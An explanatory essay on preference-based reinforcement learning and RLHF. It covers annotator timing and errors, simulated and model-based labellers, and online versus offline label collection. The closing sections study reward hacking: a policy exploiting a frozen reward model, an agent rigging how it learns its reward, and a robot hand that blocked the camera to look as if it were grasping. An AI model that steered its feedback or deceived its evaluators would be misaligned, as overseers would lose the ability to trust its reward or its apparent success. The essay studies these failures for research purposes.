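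If the agent discovers a trick just after such a session, it can practise it for 12 times as long as with the simulated annotator before anyone rates it poorly. The agent's replay buffer held a million steps of its own play, so the trick could fill the whole buffer by the next session.

The system could instead pause the agent until the answers arrive. Every label would then concern the current policy, but the computer would sit idle and the slowest annotator would determine how long the run took. The 2017 system let the agent continue, so its labels depended on when contractors worked.

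Suppose a Pong agent changes its style of play every hour for ten hours, and the schedule calls for 100 labels per hour. If the contractors all work during the same two hours and give 500 labels in each, they reach the planned total of 1,000 but cover only two of the ten styles. Many of the labels will concern nearly identical rallies, and the reward model will have to extrapolate to the other eight styles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that such uneven labelling is one reason human labels often did worse than simulated ones on Atari, though it did not test this separately from human error. It also attributes the irregular progress of its human-labelled Hopper run to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

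A queue could spread the labels more evenly by saving 100 pairs from each hour until somebody arrives to judge them. But many of those labels would come too late to correct the play they describe. Avoiding both uneven and late labels requires enough people to judge pairs throughout the run.

An even workload would be easier to staff than one that starts with a rush. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared a constant rate of queries with rates that rose or fell during training. The falling schedule began with twice as many queries per session as the constant one, and the rising schedule with half as many. With PEBBLE and a perfect simulated annotator, the schedule made no big difference on most tasks. This weakens the case for the falling schedules in both Atari studies, although the benchmark included no Atari games.

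### People against programs

Human labels clearly beat simulated ones on only one of the 2017 robot tasks, Ant, where contractors had to prioritize standing upright above everything else. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the learner less. The advantage of human labels therefore came at least partly from a well-chosen instruction.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for agents that also had demonstrations. Human labels were better only in BeamRider, similar in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some of what people missed was harmless. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of tiles, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, but its rewards still matched the game score well over 1,000 steps.

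In a more recent offline comparison, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on seven datasets, once with labels from a program and once with human labels. Four people without a background in robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks, and the labels for the walking and hopping tasks came from an earlier study. The average score was 78.6 with the program's labels and 75.5 with human ones. The whole gap came from two datasets of a walking robot, where human labels lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8 and from 66.3 to 59.4. On the other five, the average was 75.2 with the program's labels and 75.6 with human ones. Human labels can evidently be as good as a program's on some tasks, but these policies learned from fixed recordings, so the labellers didn't have to keep up with a changing agent.

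In another experiment, people sometimes disagreed with the benchmark's true reward because they had a different idea of good movement. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers label a robot's behaviour after a short practice round. The paper shows a pair of clips in which the one with the higher true reward can look clumsy or indirect, and reports that most of the volunteers preferred the other clip in such comparisons. However, the screen displayed each clip's total true reward to help with unclear choices. The volunteers didn't always follow this number, but it may have influenced close decisions. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well human labels would work for tasks without a reward function, where no such number would be available.

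### Mistakes and different aims

When an agent trained on human labels gets a low score, the annotators may have made mistakes or wanted something other than a high score. Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their annotators, then added random errors to a simulated annotator's answers. Errors at those rates had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. They attribute the poor results in Pong and Breakout to annotators who prioritized hitting the ball over scoring.

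More labels help when annotators make random mistakes, but not when they want the agent to do something different. Suppose a Pong annotator wants the agent to score but presses the wrong key 10% of the time. She chooses a winning shot over an ordinary return in 90% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to give the winning shot a reward 2.2 higher. Her mistakes limit the size of this difference, but its sign is right, and more labels make the estimate more precise. If another annotator prefers the ordinary return 90% of the time, the learned difference is −2.2, and more labels make that estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

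The Pong results don't fit this example perfectly, because the agent trained on human labels improved significantly with more labels. Its annotators may also have cared about points, but less than about hitting the ball, and an agent needs more comparisons to learn a secondary aim. The 5% to 10% mistake rate is also hard to interpret, because it would include some deliberate choices if Ibarz and colleagues counted every answer that contradicted the game score as a mistake.

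The instructions could have contributed to the problem in Breakout. The 2017 guide for that game lists "hit the ball with the paddle" first and breaking the blocks second. The Pong guide mentions only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from passing the agent's paddle. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors, as in 2017, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. If the contractors also received the 2017 game guides, those judging Breakout were partly following instructions, while those judging Pong added a goal that wasn't in the guide.

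Well-meaning annotators can also produce a bad reward. In the games that are hard to explore, they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour.

Researchers can also train annotators to judge in the way that the reward model assumes. In a 2025 experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* taught one group to judge clips by partial return and another by regret, while a control group received neither kind of training. Each person then labelled 50 pairs without seeing the true reward. Both kinds of training brought people's answers closer to the intended model. Labels from the regret group led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did. Those from the partial-return group led to comparatively poor behaviour,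 so closer agreement with the intended model was not enough to ensure good results.

Tiredness probably matters too, but the evidence is thin. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that errors become more common after long periods of judging, but doesn't measure this. *CRED* (2026), which studied robots in tabletop and navigation tasks, avoided the problem by asking each of its 25 participants only six queries per task and limiting the number of methods they compared. It also measured their workload and how easy they found the choices, but such a short study can't show how someone's judgement changes over five hours of Pong.

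### What B-Pref simulates

*B-Pref* makes simulated annotators more realistic by adding one human weakness at a time. The last column of the table shows their answers for two clips with total rewards of 6.0 and 5.6.

| Annotator | Rule | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | Chooses the higher total | The first clip |
| Uncertain | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula | The first clip, 60% of the time |
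| Mistaken | Chooses the higher total, then reverses 10% of answers | The first clip, 90% of the time |
| Skipping | Discards the pair if neither total reaches a threshold | None, if the threshold is above 6.0 |
| Undecided | Declares a tie if the totals are close | A tie, if the threshold is above 0.4 |
| Short-sighted | Reduces the weight of each step by 10% for every step that follows it | Depends on when the rewards came |

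The uncertain and mistaken annotators err on different comparisons. If two clips had total rewards of 6.0 and 1.0, the uncertain annotator would choose the worse clip less than 1% of the time, while the mistaken one would still choose it 10% of the time. The short-sighted annotator gives a reward at the start of a 25-step clip only 8% of the weight of one at the end.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with correct labels, but often badly with the uncertain and mistaken annotators. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, allowing ties or skipped queries worked better than forcing a choice on every pair. This supports giving annotators "tie" and "can't tell" keys, as was done in 2017. On the same task, selecting pairs by the reward model's uncertainty also worked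 better than selecting them at random, even though it produced more ties.

All six simulated annotators base their answers on the task's true reward, so the benchmark can't test whether a method copes with people who have a different aim, such as having the robot hit the ball instead of scoring. Lee and colleagues note that a user could combine several weaknesses in one annotator, which would be more realistic, but the benchmark still would not cover delay or fatigue. They also list as limitations that its tasks use direct measurements of the robot rather than images, and frequent rewards rather than rare ones. Montezuma's Revenge, the game most sensitive to mistakes in the study by Ibarz and colleagues, has both images and rare rewards.

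### Volunteers who only guide exploration

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) presents HuGE, a method designed for feedback that is often wrong, late or missing. People say which of two situations is closer to a goal, such as an open microwave door, and HuGE learns scores from their answers. It uses these scores only to guide where the robot explores next, not as a reward.

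The procedure has four steps:

1. A network learns from the comparisons to estimate each situation's distance from the goal.
2. The system picks a situation that the robot has already reached, usually one that seems close to the goal.
3. The robot returns to it and acts at random from there.
4. The policy learns from the recorded movements how to reach every situation that the robot actually reached.

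The last step needs no human judgement. If the robot was trying to open the microwave and ended up at the sink, the recording is still a correct example of how to get to the sink.

The probability of choosing a situation $s$ in the second step is proportional to $e^{-\alpha f(s)}$, where $f(s)$ is its estimated distance from the goal and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the estimate affects the choice. With $\alpha=1$ and estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Even if mistaken answers reversed the order, the robot would start from the best of the three situations 9% of the time. Wrong answers slow the search without training the policy toward the wrong outcome.

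Torne and colleagues tested this with 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, all acquaintances of people involved in the project. The volunteers used their own phones or computers to help a simulated robot open two cabinets and a microwave. The researchers suggested that each volunteer give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average. After every 50 attempts by the robot, the system requested 20 labels. If nobody responded within 30 seconds, it skipped the batch and continued training.

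The robot learned better from the volunteers' 2,678 labels than from labels generated by a program. Torne and colleagues suggest that people conveyed more information than the simple reward behind the program's answers. The robot also did better with the crowd's labels than with 1,670 labels from four people. The researchers take this as a sign that variety among annotators does no harm, but the crowd also provided 60% more labels.

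Torne and colleagues also trained a real robot, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. One person gave 150 labels over six hours, or one every 2.4 minutes, while the robot learned to draw the letter U. A person can easily keep up with that pace, so the robot's time is the limiting factor. In a simulated navigation task, asking for labels more often reduced the number of steps the agent needed but increased the number of labels. They therefore suggest frequent labels for real robots and less frequent ones in simulation, where extra attempts are easy to run.

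HuGE only works for tasks where success means reaching a particular situation. It could learn to open a microwave, but the comparisons couldn't teach it to open the door gently, because they don't affect how the policy moves. HuGE also doesn't make early exploration safe. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) objects to online preference learning in general because users have to stay in the training loop, where unsafe early behaviour may put them or the hardware at risk.

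### Asking a model instead of a person

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the annotator in PEBBLE's loop with a vision-language model. The model received two images from the agent's experience and one sentence describing the goal. It described and compared the images, then chose the better one or reported no difference. The system discarded pairs with no reported difference. The researchers used Gemini Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for folding a cloth, where Gemini Pro performed poorly.

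On six of the seven tasks, these labels worked as well as or better than labels from a program that knew the true reward. Sweeping a cube into a hole went better with the model's labels, possibly because the benchmark's reward also gives points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. On all seven tasks, asking the model to score each image separately worked worse than asking it to compare images, so comparing seems to work better for models as well as for people.

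The model was more often wrong or undecided when two images showed similar progress. Newer models may have this problem less often, but even a stronger model can't tell from a single image how fast or smoothly something is moving. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the robot invisible in the images to focus the model on the object. This is easy in a simulator but requires image editing with a real robot. The experiments didn't include human annotators, so they show that a model can replace a simulated annotator on these tasks but don't show whether it judges as well as a person.

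Simpler image models have done less well. *Preference VLM* (2025) examined a reward based on how closely an image matches a written description of the task. The reward tracked some of an expert's progress but was too coarse for handling objects, and the paper calls fine-tuning with human feedback essential. Labeling speed matters less when the recordings are fixed. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses a model to label pairs from an existing dataset before policy training begins.

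*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a crowd of language models and no images. Each model receives a description of the task and writes a short program that uses the robot's recorded states and actions to score a whole segment. These programs can measure smoothness, which a single image can't show, and they can score each new pair without another call to the language model. But they can only use quantities that the robot or simulator records.

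The programs often weight the same criteria differently, so PrefCLM combines their scores instead of counting votes. If one program scores two clips 8 and 2, and another scores them 4 and 6, a vote would be tied. PrefCLM gives the first program more weight because its scores are further apart, and chooses the first clip. On standard tasks, the combined labels were competitive with those from expert-written reward functions.

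People can still take part without comparing clips. A user watches the robot's current behaviour and describes what should change, and the language models revise their scoring programs. In a study with ten users, this significantly increased their satisfaction with the robot. Someone who wants a feeding robot to move slowly can say so, whereas a preference label would only show that she liked one clip better.

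## Do fresh preferences help language models too?

A language model can learn from comparisons in much the same way as a Pong agent. The policy is the model itself, and its behaviour is the text it writes. A query consists of a prompt, such as a question or an article to summarise, and two responses to it. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model normally gives each response a single score instead of scoring every step, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the two scores directly.

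Training starts from a model that can already write, so even the first queries compare readable answers, whereas people judging an untrained robot may see only twitching. A penalty for moving too far from this starting model usually keeps the text readable later on. New behaviour is also easy to generate, because the model can write many responses to the same prompt without breaking anything or needing a simulator. But a person still has to read the responses before choosing one, so labels are scarce.

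### From a continuous stream to weekly rounds

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected labels online while training GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. Labellers picked the best of four responses. Before training episode $n$, the system needed

$$l(n)=N_0+(N-N_0)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{n}{n_{\max}}\right)^2\right]$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected at the start, $N$ is the total, and $n_{\max}$ is two million episodes. Three quarters of the later labels therefore came in the first half of training. If the labellers fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

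Online collection made no difference on two tasks in which the model continued a story in a happy or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels, readers preferred the online model's text 50% and 52% of the time over text from a model trained only on labels for the starting model's responses. Fresh labels had little to add on these tasks, since 5,000 labels already worked about as well as 20,000.

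When summarization models were trained on 60,000 labels, the online model beat the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 71% for Reddit. These figures compare single training runs, which vary a lot. On Reddit posts, the online model trained on 60,000 labels lost 60% of its comparisons with one trained on 30,000, so luck may explain part of the advantage over offline collection.

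The online model had also mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed online collection for their failure to catch this, because it made quality control harder. By the time they found a careless labeller, they might already have trained the reward model on that person's answers. A bug in any part of the system also stopped the whole run. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead.

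Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this advice. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained their models on all the labels collected so far. They call this offline, but it was periodic collection, because the batches included summaries from the current policy. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. In the earlier study, labellers agreed with the researchers on only 46% of Reddit queries, while the researchers agreed with each other on 60%. The percentages aren't comparable across the studies, because choosing among four summaries is harder than choosing between two, but only in the earlier study did labellers agree with the researchers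 less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

People preferred summaries from the smaller of the two new models to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained only on examples, the figure was 43%. These results don't show that batches produce better models than a continuous stream, because Stiennon and colleagues also changed the model size, the training algorithm and the supervision of labellers. Batches were good enough to get these results, and they gave the researchers time to check the labels.

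*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used much shorter rounds. At Anthropic, crowdworkers talked to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. About once a week, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy, then gave the crowdworkers the new version. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. The new conversations also contained more very good responses, which had been rare in the earlier data. To support their conclusions, the researchers also cite experiments that held the amount of data fixed.

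They also tested what happens without fresh labels. They split a fixed dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy on the first model's scores. The two reward models' scores agreed fairly well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy's responses higher than the second did, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first half of the labels.

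Meta used a similar weekly routine for Llama 2, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and kept 1.5 million older open-source comparisons in the training data throughout. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the reward models and the chat models improved as more labels came in, but later versions had both more labels and fresher ones. Training in rounds also suits large models because each update is expensive, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches for this reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still says that the two main challenges with preference data are the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need for labels on the model's own responses.

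### Fresh responses without fresh labels

These projects changed the responses and the labels together. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the labels fixed and changed only the source of the responses. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled existing pairs of responses. The offline method trained a policy directly on these pairs. The online method used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then chose between new responses that the policy generated throughout training. "Online" here means that the policy keeps generating new responses while the preference model stays fixed, as in the 2017 Pong test in which all the labels were collected at the start.

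The online policies still did better. At the same distance from the starting model, they generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. Both methods eventually got worse with further training, as agents trained on frozen rewards did in some Atari games. Papers on language models, such as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), call this overoptimisation.

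Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the difference.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online training covers more varied responses | Train offline on everything from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on a chat dataset |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by a finished online policy | No better than the original pairs |
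| Offline policies are poor at telling which response is better | Compare their accuracy with their win rates | Little correlation |
| The training method causes trouble by pushing losing responses down | Train only on the winning responses | The gap remains on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Use policies up to about 16 times larger | The gap narrows slowly, with unclear results on chat |

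The first result is the most surprising, because the offline policy received the same responses and labels as the online one, just in a different order. In an online run, each pair comes from roughly the policy that is about to learn from it. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but heavy shuffling did. So responses seem to need to be recent, but not brand new, which is encouraging for anyone who collects labels in rounds.

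Coverage isn't completely ruled out, though. When the policy trained only on winning responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled data also came closer to matching online training on two of three datasets.

A small example shows one way that offline training can go wrong. The method rewards the policy for widening the gap

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

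where $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes each of them 10% of the time. If training lowers the winner to 5% and the loser to 1%, the gap rises from 0 to 1.61. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but it writes the better response half as often, and it spends 94% of its time on responses that nobody compared, up from 80%. An online method would soon sample some of those and have them judged. In the actual experiments, winning responses from the dataset became less likely under both methods, but the drop was largest offline.

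The frozen judge also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original pairs. New labels might have corrected this, but the experiment had none.

### Ten times fewer choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined fresh responses with fresh labels. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Each prompt yielded one choice between two responses, and the choices arrived in batches of 64. They compared four methods:

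1. Offline: the starting model writes all the pairs. A reward model trains on the choices, then a policy trains on the frozen reward model.
2. Periodic: after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, a newly trained policy takes over writing the pairs. Each round trains the reward model and the policy again from their starting points, using all the choices so far.
3. Online: the reward model and the policy both change a little after every batch.
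4. Online with uncertainty-guided pairs: the system also chooses which two responses to compare.

Over 200,000 choices, the periodic method goes through about eight rounds, while the online methods update 3,125 times. The online methods also make full use of how easy it is to generate text. For every 64 choices, the plain version writes 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 32 responses per choice. The policy learns from the labelled pairs and from other pairs whose two responses get very different scores from the reward model.

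The guided version checks all 120 possible pairs of the 16 responses to a prompt and selects the pair on which an ensemble disagrees most. The ensemble is 100 small networks attached to one large reward model, and together they add less than 5% to its size. Driss and colleagues had objected that the members of such ensembles quickly become too similar. Here each member includes a second small network with random weights that never change, so some of the differences between members last until training on labels removes them.

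In one prompt, the task was to identify the sentiment of a remark about water in food. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral". A preference label for the first pair would give the reward model almost no information about sentiment.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the guided method matched offline training on 200,000. Periodic and plain online training also did much better than offline training, but the tenfold reduction in choices applies only to the guided method.

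### The nudge that prevents a collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while in these experiments and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by changing the signal that tells the policy how much to raise or lower the probability of a response $Y$ after comparing it with $Y'$:

$$p(Y \succ Y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $Y$ wins, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. The system applies the formula to both responses. If $p$ is 0.7 for the better one, the signals without the nudge are 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out. With $\epsilon=0.05$ (a value chosen only for illustration), they are 0.25 and −0.15, so on balance the policy becomes slightly more likely to write responses like the ones it just wrote. Two equally good responses get 0.05 each instead of 0.

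The nudge may help because making one response less likely makes others more likely without controlling which ones, and some of them may be worse, as in the offline example with 94%. The experiments show that the nudge helps, but not that this is the reason. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided its effects, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

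### A simulator and an extrapolation

A simulator made these comparisons in place of people. It was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model trained on real human feedback. It scored each response, and the system then picked the preferred one at random, using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. The same simulator evaluated the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts, so the tenfold saving applies to learning the simulator's preferences. If the simulator gives higher scores to a confident tone, a policy that learns to sound confident will score higher whether or not people would agree.

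Choosing pairs may also help less with a real crowd, as in Zhou and Biyik's test. The simulator's choices are random but always follow a single set of preferences. People would also have to finish a batch of 64 comparisons before each of the 3,125 updates. Outside researchers may find the result hard to check, since Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce it.

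Their larger claim, a 1,000-fold saving with a million choices, is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate to the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each method. If both curves hold, the number of offline choices needed to match $n$ guided ones grows as $n$ to the power of the ratio between the two values of $b$. A tenfold saving at 20,000 choices and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold.

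No method received more than 200,000 choices. The projection therefore extends the guided curve to five times the amount of data tested, and the offline curve to 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that every method will eventually win all its comparisons. If offline training levelled off below that, no number of offline labels would match the guided method, and a ratio between the two would be meaningless.

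### Four rounds of overoptimisation

Fresh labels reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of periodic collection with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human annotators. In each round, the latest policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, the simulated annotator compared them, and a policy then trained for 6,000 steps with only a weak penalty for diverging from the starting model.

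In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every design still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

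Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds gave the best results. By the fourth round, this version had four times as much data as in the first, so its success could be due to the amount of data as much as its freshness. But a version trained only on the newest labels also improved greatly on the first round, with no more data than the first reward model had. This is good evidence that labels on recent responses are more useful than the same number on the starting model's responses, although this version had four runs instead of the usual eight. No experiment used 4,000 labels on the starting model's responses, so we don't know how well an equally large fixed dataset would do.

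Wolf and colleagues also varied where the policy started each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average true scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the original model and the previous round's policy led to steady improvement but didn't rescue the worst runs. A better reward model therefore can't always fix a policy that has already overoptimised. Tien and colleagues never reset their robot's policy, so it may have had the same problem.

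Asghari and colleagues' online policy never goes back to the starting model, yet it kept improving. It may have avoided the problem because it gets new labels after every small change, while Wolf and colleagues' policies had thousands of steps to exploit a frozen reward model. The two experiments also used very different model sizes and training methods, so comparing them can't show whether the new labels made the difference.

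### When one response almost always wins

Labels on new responses can still provide very little information if the other response in each pair is much worse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with a reward of 5 beats one with a reward of 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and a response with a reward of 6 beats it in 99.8%. People would need to compare each good response with the bad one about 2,000 times for the difference between these win rates to be twice its standard error. If they compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons would be enough.

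Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that earlier online methods have a real weakness. The proven limits on how many labels those methods need grow exponentially with $R$, the range of possible rewards. This matters most for prompts such as questions with one correct answer, where a right response beats a wrong one nearly every time.

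Their method, SE-POPO, trains the policy in about $R$ stages. The policy first learns to beat responses from the starting model, and in each later stage it learns to beat responses from the policy trained in the previous stage. It also gets a bonus for exploring responses that might beat the current opponent's. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows no faster than $R^7$, under assumptions that include a simple linear form for the preferences.

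The result describes how the number of labels grows with the range $R$, but it doesn't tell you how many to collect in practice. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 21. When $R$ is 10, $R^7$ is ten million and $e^R$ is about 22,000.

In practice, the gain was small. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a preference model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. They compared SE-POPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, and XPO, a version of DPO with an exploration bonus. The table shows win rates on new prompts of the same kind as those used in training.

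| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 62.4% | 66.6% | 72.4% |
| XPO | 62.6% | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| SE-POPO | 62.5% | 68.2% | 73.3% |

Two more rounds added about ten points for every method, while the methods differed by less than one point in the last round. SE-POPO had a clearer lead on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, where it scored 40.1 against 36.1 for DPO after adjustment for length. Its responses were also slightly longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the exploration bonus.

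In a separate experiment with DPO, they varied which model supplied the second response in each pair. When both responses came from the latest policy, the model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time after three rounds. When one response always came from the starting model, it won 89.4% of the time. The difference looks small partly because the starting model is a weak opponent, which leaves the win rate little room to rise. Asghari and colleagues avoid weak opponents during online training by taking both responses from the current policy. But they measure win rates against the starting model, so these become less sensitive to further improvement as they approach 100%.

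## Can asking during training corrupt the reward?

Fresh labels are useful because people judge what the policy does now, but the policy also influences those labels because its behaviour determines which clips people compare and how the clips look. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence over the people whose answers train its reward model. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward while maximising it, and works out when the agent can gain by steering what it learns.

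### A child who chooses which parent to ask

In the running example, a child has to learn whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, since becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", while becoming a doctor earns a reward of 1 if the answer is "doctor".

Suppose the parents always agree, and the child just doesn't know on which career. Asking either parent then reveals a fact about the world that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Formally,

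$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

where $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The environment alone determines which reward is right, and the agent's actions only provide evidence about the environment.

Now suppose the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The child can then choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. This makes the process riggable, meaning that the average reward function the agent ends up with depends on its policy. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, then asking her is the worse action under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

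A process can also be unriggable but still influenceable. If each parent independently says "banker" half the time, the child's choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the chance of hearing "banker". But when the parents disagree, that choice still decides which answer the child gets.

An agent can exploit a learning process even when the process is unriggable. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. With or without the change, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

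Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards. In an unriggable process, an optimal agent never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another policy under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make such a policy optimal.

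They also trained agents in a small grid world. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker's reward, reaching a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and each step subtracts 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her.

| What the parents say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
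| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoids a question because it would not benefit from the answer. Until it asks, both reward functions have equal weight, so the money is still worth 5 (half of 10).

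### Which assumptions does an ordinary loop meet?

Online preference learning is riggable by this definition. In the divided Pong crowd, for example, seeing a medium rally changed which outcome the averaged reward ranked first, from the quick winner to the long rally. An agent that found long rallies easier could therefore play a few medium ones to make the reward favor long ones. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs is riggable.

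But their theory also assumes an agent that knows how its actions affect what it learns, and that maximises the reward it will have learned by the end:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

The Pong agent doesn't do this. Each update makes it more likely to take actions that the current reward model scores highly, but has no term for how those actions will later change the reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses designs in which the agent judges its plans by the current reward function. Under assumptions the paper calls reasonable, such agents have no reason to tamper with the reward as a means to an end.

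Armstrong and colleagues propose the counterfactual reward as a remedy, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent maximises the reward that people would have taught if some fixed default policy had been running. The closest equivalent in a preference loop is to collect every label on clips from one fixed policy. That rules out rigging, but the 2017 researchers did the same when they collected all their labels at the start, and their Pong agent learned to rally forever. If the agent can't influence the reward, the reward can't include people's judgements of anything new the agent does.

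### A hand in front of the camera

An agent can win mistaken approval without planning to. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post announcing the 2017 system, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

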